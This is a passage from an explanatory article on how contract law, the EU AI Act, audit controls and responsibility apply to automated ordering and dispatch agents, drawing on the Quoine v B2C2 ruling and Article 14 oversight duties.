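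With few offers left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay their loans and automatically bought ether for them at B2C2's price. They paid about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin (309.25 ether at 0.04 bitcoin each). Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Four of the five judges held that the trades were valid and that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them. The programs were deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, so the majority considered what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he had set it to profit from that. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected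 happened. The next morning he emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown", but what he had realised by then did not matter because the contracts had already been made.

The fifth judge, Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He concluded that any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen a fundamental error at once.

Suppose the shop chain's supplier had programmed its software to accept any order it could fill from stock, without considering that an order might be a mistake. On the majority's approach, the order for 1,000 units would probably bind the chain, even if a sales manager noticed the mistake the next morning. But if the manager left the software running in the hope of another such order, his knowledge would count against the supplier for any it accepted the next night.

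The majority also distinguished a mistake about a term of the contract from a mistaken reason for making it. They cited an English case in which a company settled a claim using the wrong unloading date for a ship. The other side noticed the error and said nothing, but the settlement was still binding. The chain may be in the same position if its agent calculated 1,000 units from a wrong lead time. It has a better case if the agent calculated 100 and a fault in the message changed this to 1,000, because the mistake is then about the quantity, which is a term of the contract. The court left open whether equity, a branch of law that can soften strict rules, would help a party whose reason was mistaken.

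The table applies both approaches to the order, assuming the chain could not reasonably have expected the order. The entries are interpretations, not court rulings.

| Situation | Model Law with Article 8 | Singapore majority |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold orders are normal before promotions | Binds the chain | Binds the chain |
| Software accepts a very unusual order and nobody looks | Supplier may be unable to rely on it | Probably binds the chain |
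| A salesperson sees the error before accepting | Supplier may not rely on it | Depends on whether the quantity or only the reason was mistaken |
| The supplier wrote its software to exploit such errors | Supplier may not rely on it | Depends on the same distinction |

The Singapore ruling is harder to apply to a language model because the model's output can differ from run to run, so its developer's intentions explain less about any one order. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines how Singapore's rules on mistake might treat such systems. The Model Law covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems.

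Companies can avoid much of this uncertainty by contract. The chain and its supplier could agree that an order above three times the recent average is not binding until a named person confirms it. Such a clause applies only if both sides have properly accepted it. Quoine had stated on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that this was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given users sufficient notice. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes standard terms for contracts between businesses, but it was still a working draft in May.

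### Which agents fall under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. These are either safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems with uses listed in the Act's Annex III. *High-risk AI systems*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a system in the second group must serve a specified purpose within a listed area. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the Annex III list as exhaustive. Ordering goods and choosing carriers are not on it, so the oversight requirement does not cover most of the agents that handle late trucks and low stock.

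Agents that help run infrastructure can be high-risk. According to INNOQ's *Annex III* summary, this category covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not include food distribution. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrows the term "safety component" to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Its introduction excludes systems that serve only efficiency, optimisation or automation. An agent that reorders spare parts for a gas network therefore probably falls outside the category, while one that shuts a valve when pressure rises dangerously could fall within it.

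Agents that manage workers are more likely to be a problem for a logistics company. Point 4(b) of Annex III covers systems that allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A dispatch agent that gives each job to the nearest free truck does not obviously do either, but one that gives the best routes to the drivers with the fewest past delays probably does both.

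A company can't avoid the high-risk category by having a manager approve every roster. In draft guidance, the European Commission says that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, although narrow procedural or preparatory tasks can qualify for an exemption. Under the draft, linked agents count as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A routing agent might therefore be covered if its delay records feed another agent that rates drivers. An agent that assesses only companies' finances, for example before ordering from a new supplier, is not high-risk. The guidance could still change, since the Commission took comments on it until 23 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026).

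The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the oversight required for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

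Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision. Only remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, normally needs two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it. A dispatch agent with a veto window could therefore comply, but probably not if its only reviewer receives 200 requests a day and has time to check 24.

These duties do not apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Union's reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

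Some of the Act's duties already apply to ordinary agents. Its transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). An agent that phones a carrier generally has to be designed to tell the person who answers that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Companies must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI they use, which is a weaker duty than the original requirement to ensure that understanding.

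### What an auditor would look for

An ordering agent outside the high-risk category still spends the company's money, so an auditor would start with who authorised it. Every agent should act under the spending authority of a named person, with written limits on each order and on the daily total. The total is easy to overlook when each order is within its limit. Suppose a purchasing manager may sign orders of up to $50,000. An agent that places 300 orders an hour, day and night, at an average of $1,000 each, commits $7.2 million a day in her name. Someone with authority over that amount should approve the arrangement. If the manager leaves, the agent's authority should lapse until a successor accepts it.

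Companies have long separated ordering from approval so that one person can't both invent a purchase and pay for it. An agent that can add a supplier, place an order, record the delivery and release the payment removes that protection, so a single forged email could be enough to steal money. Having a second agent approve purchases restores the protection only if that agent checks them against an independent record.

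The same separation of duties should apply to changing the agent's spending limits. If a buyer with authority to spend $5,000 can raise the agent's cap to $50,000, she can make the agent place orders that she is not allowed to place herself. An auditor can try this in a test system and see whether the software requires a second person's approval.

Logs should let someone reconstruct what information the agent had when it acted. They should record each input, its source and the time it arrived, along with the limits in force and the version of the software and its instructions. If the agent uses a language model, the log should also include the model's original output, since running the model again may produce a different order. The recorded times can show who made a mistake. Suppose a supplier's correction of a wrong lead time arrived at 9:20. An agent that placed the order at 9:14 could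 not have used the correction, but an order placed at 9:30 would suggest a fault on the buyer's side.

Such records would also help the shop chain argue that it could not have expected the order for 1,000 units. UNCITRAL gives operation logs as an example of information that other laws might require a company to disclose, but notes that they may be unavailable when an outside provider runs the system. A company should therefore get a right to the logs in its contract with the provider, and store a copy that neither the agent nor its operators can alter. A simple audit is to pick twenty past orders, including some bad ones, and ask staff to explain each from the log alone.

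### Blame for decisions nobody could follow

At 300 orders an hour, the agent places one every twelve seconds. The manager who formally authorized it could not keep up with the orders even if she stayed awake all night, and it is not obvious that she should answer for a duplicate order placed at 03:00.

Perhaps nobody should answer for such a decision. People normally blame someone only for what that person could have known and controlled, and someone who never saw an agent's order had neither knowledge of it nor control over it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The argument is plausible when an agent fails in a way that competent testing could not have revealed, but if it were applied more widely, a company could escape blame by buying faster software.

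It is usually fairer to look at the choices people made earlier, when they had time to think. Someone set the caps, decided how many tests were enough and accepted that nobody would check the orders before morning. The majority in Quoine similarly looked back to the programming of the software, although they were deciding whether a contract was valid, not whom to blame. On this view, the manager answers for letting the agent run without a daily limit, but not for each order it placed. But several people usually share these choices, and each can blame the others.

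It is fair to blame the reviewer on duty, as the last person in a position to stop the order, only if she had the time, information and power to do so. The abilities listed in Article 14 are a reasonable minimum even for agents outside the high-risk category, but a reviewer who has four seconds per request can make little use of a stop button.

The company can also be required to pay even when no one was at fault. It profits from the agent's speed and can insure against errors, so it makes sense not to require the supplier to prove who was careless. Article 10 of the Model Law takes a related position that using an automated system does not by itself excuse a company from breaking the law. But if the company always pays and no individual ever has to explain a decision, managers have less reason to spend money on tests and monitoring.

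The company can have a duty to pay for a loss while a manager has a duty to explain her choices. Suppose the manager asks in writing for an hourly comparison of orders with the plan, and a director refuses to fund it. If duplicate orders then go unnoticed for 16 hours, the company bears the loss, and the director has more to answer for than the manager named in the agent's authorization. The manager shares the responsibility if she could have switched the agent off until the check was in place.
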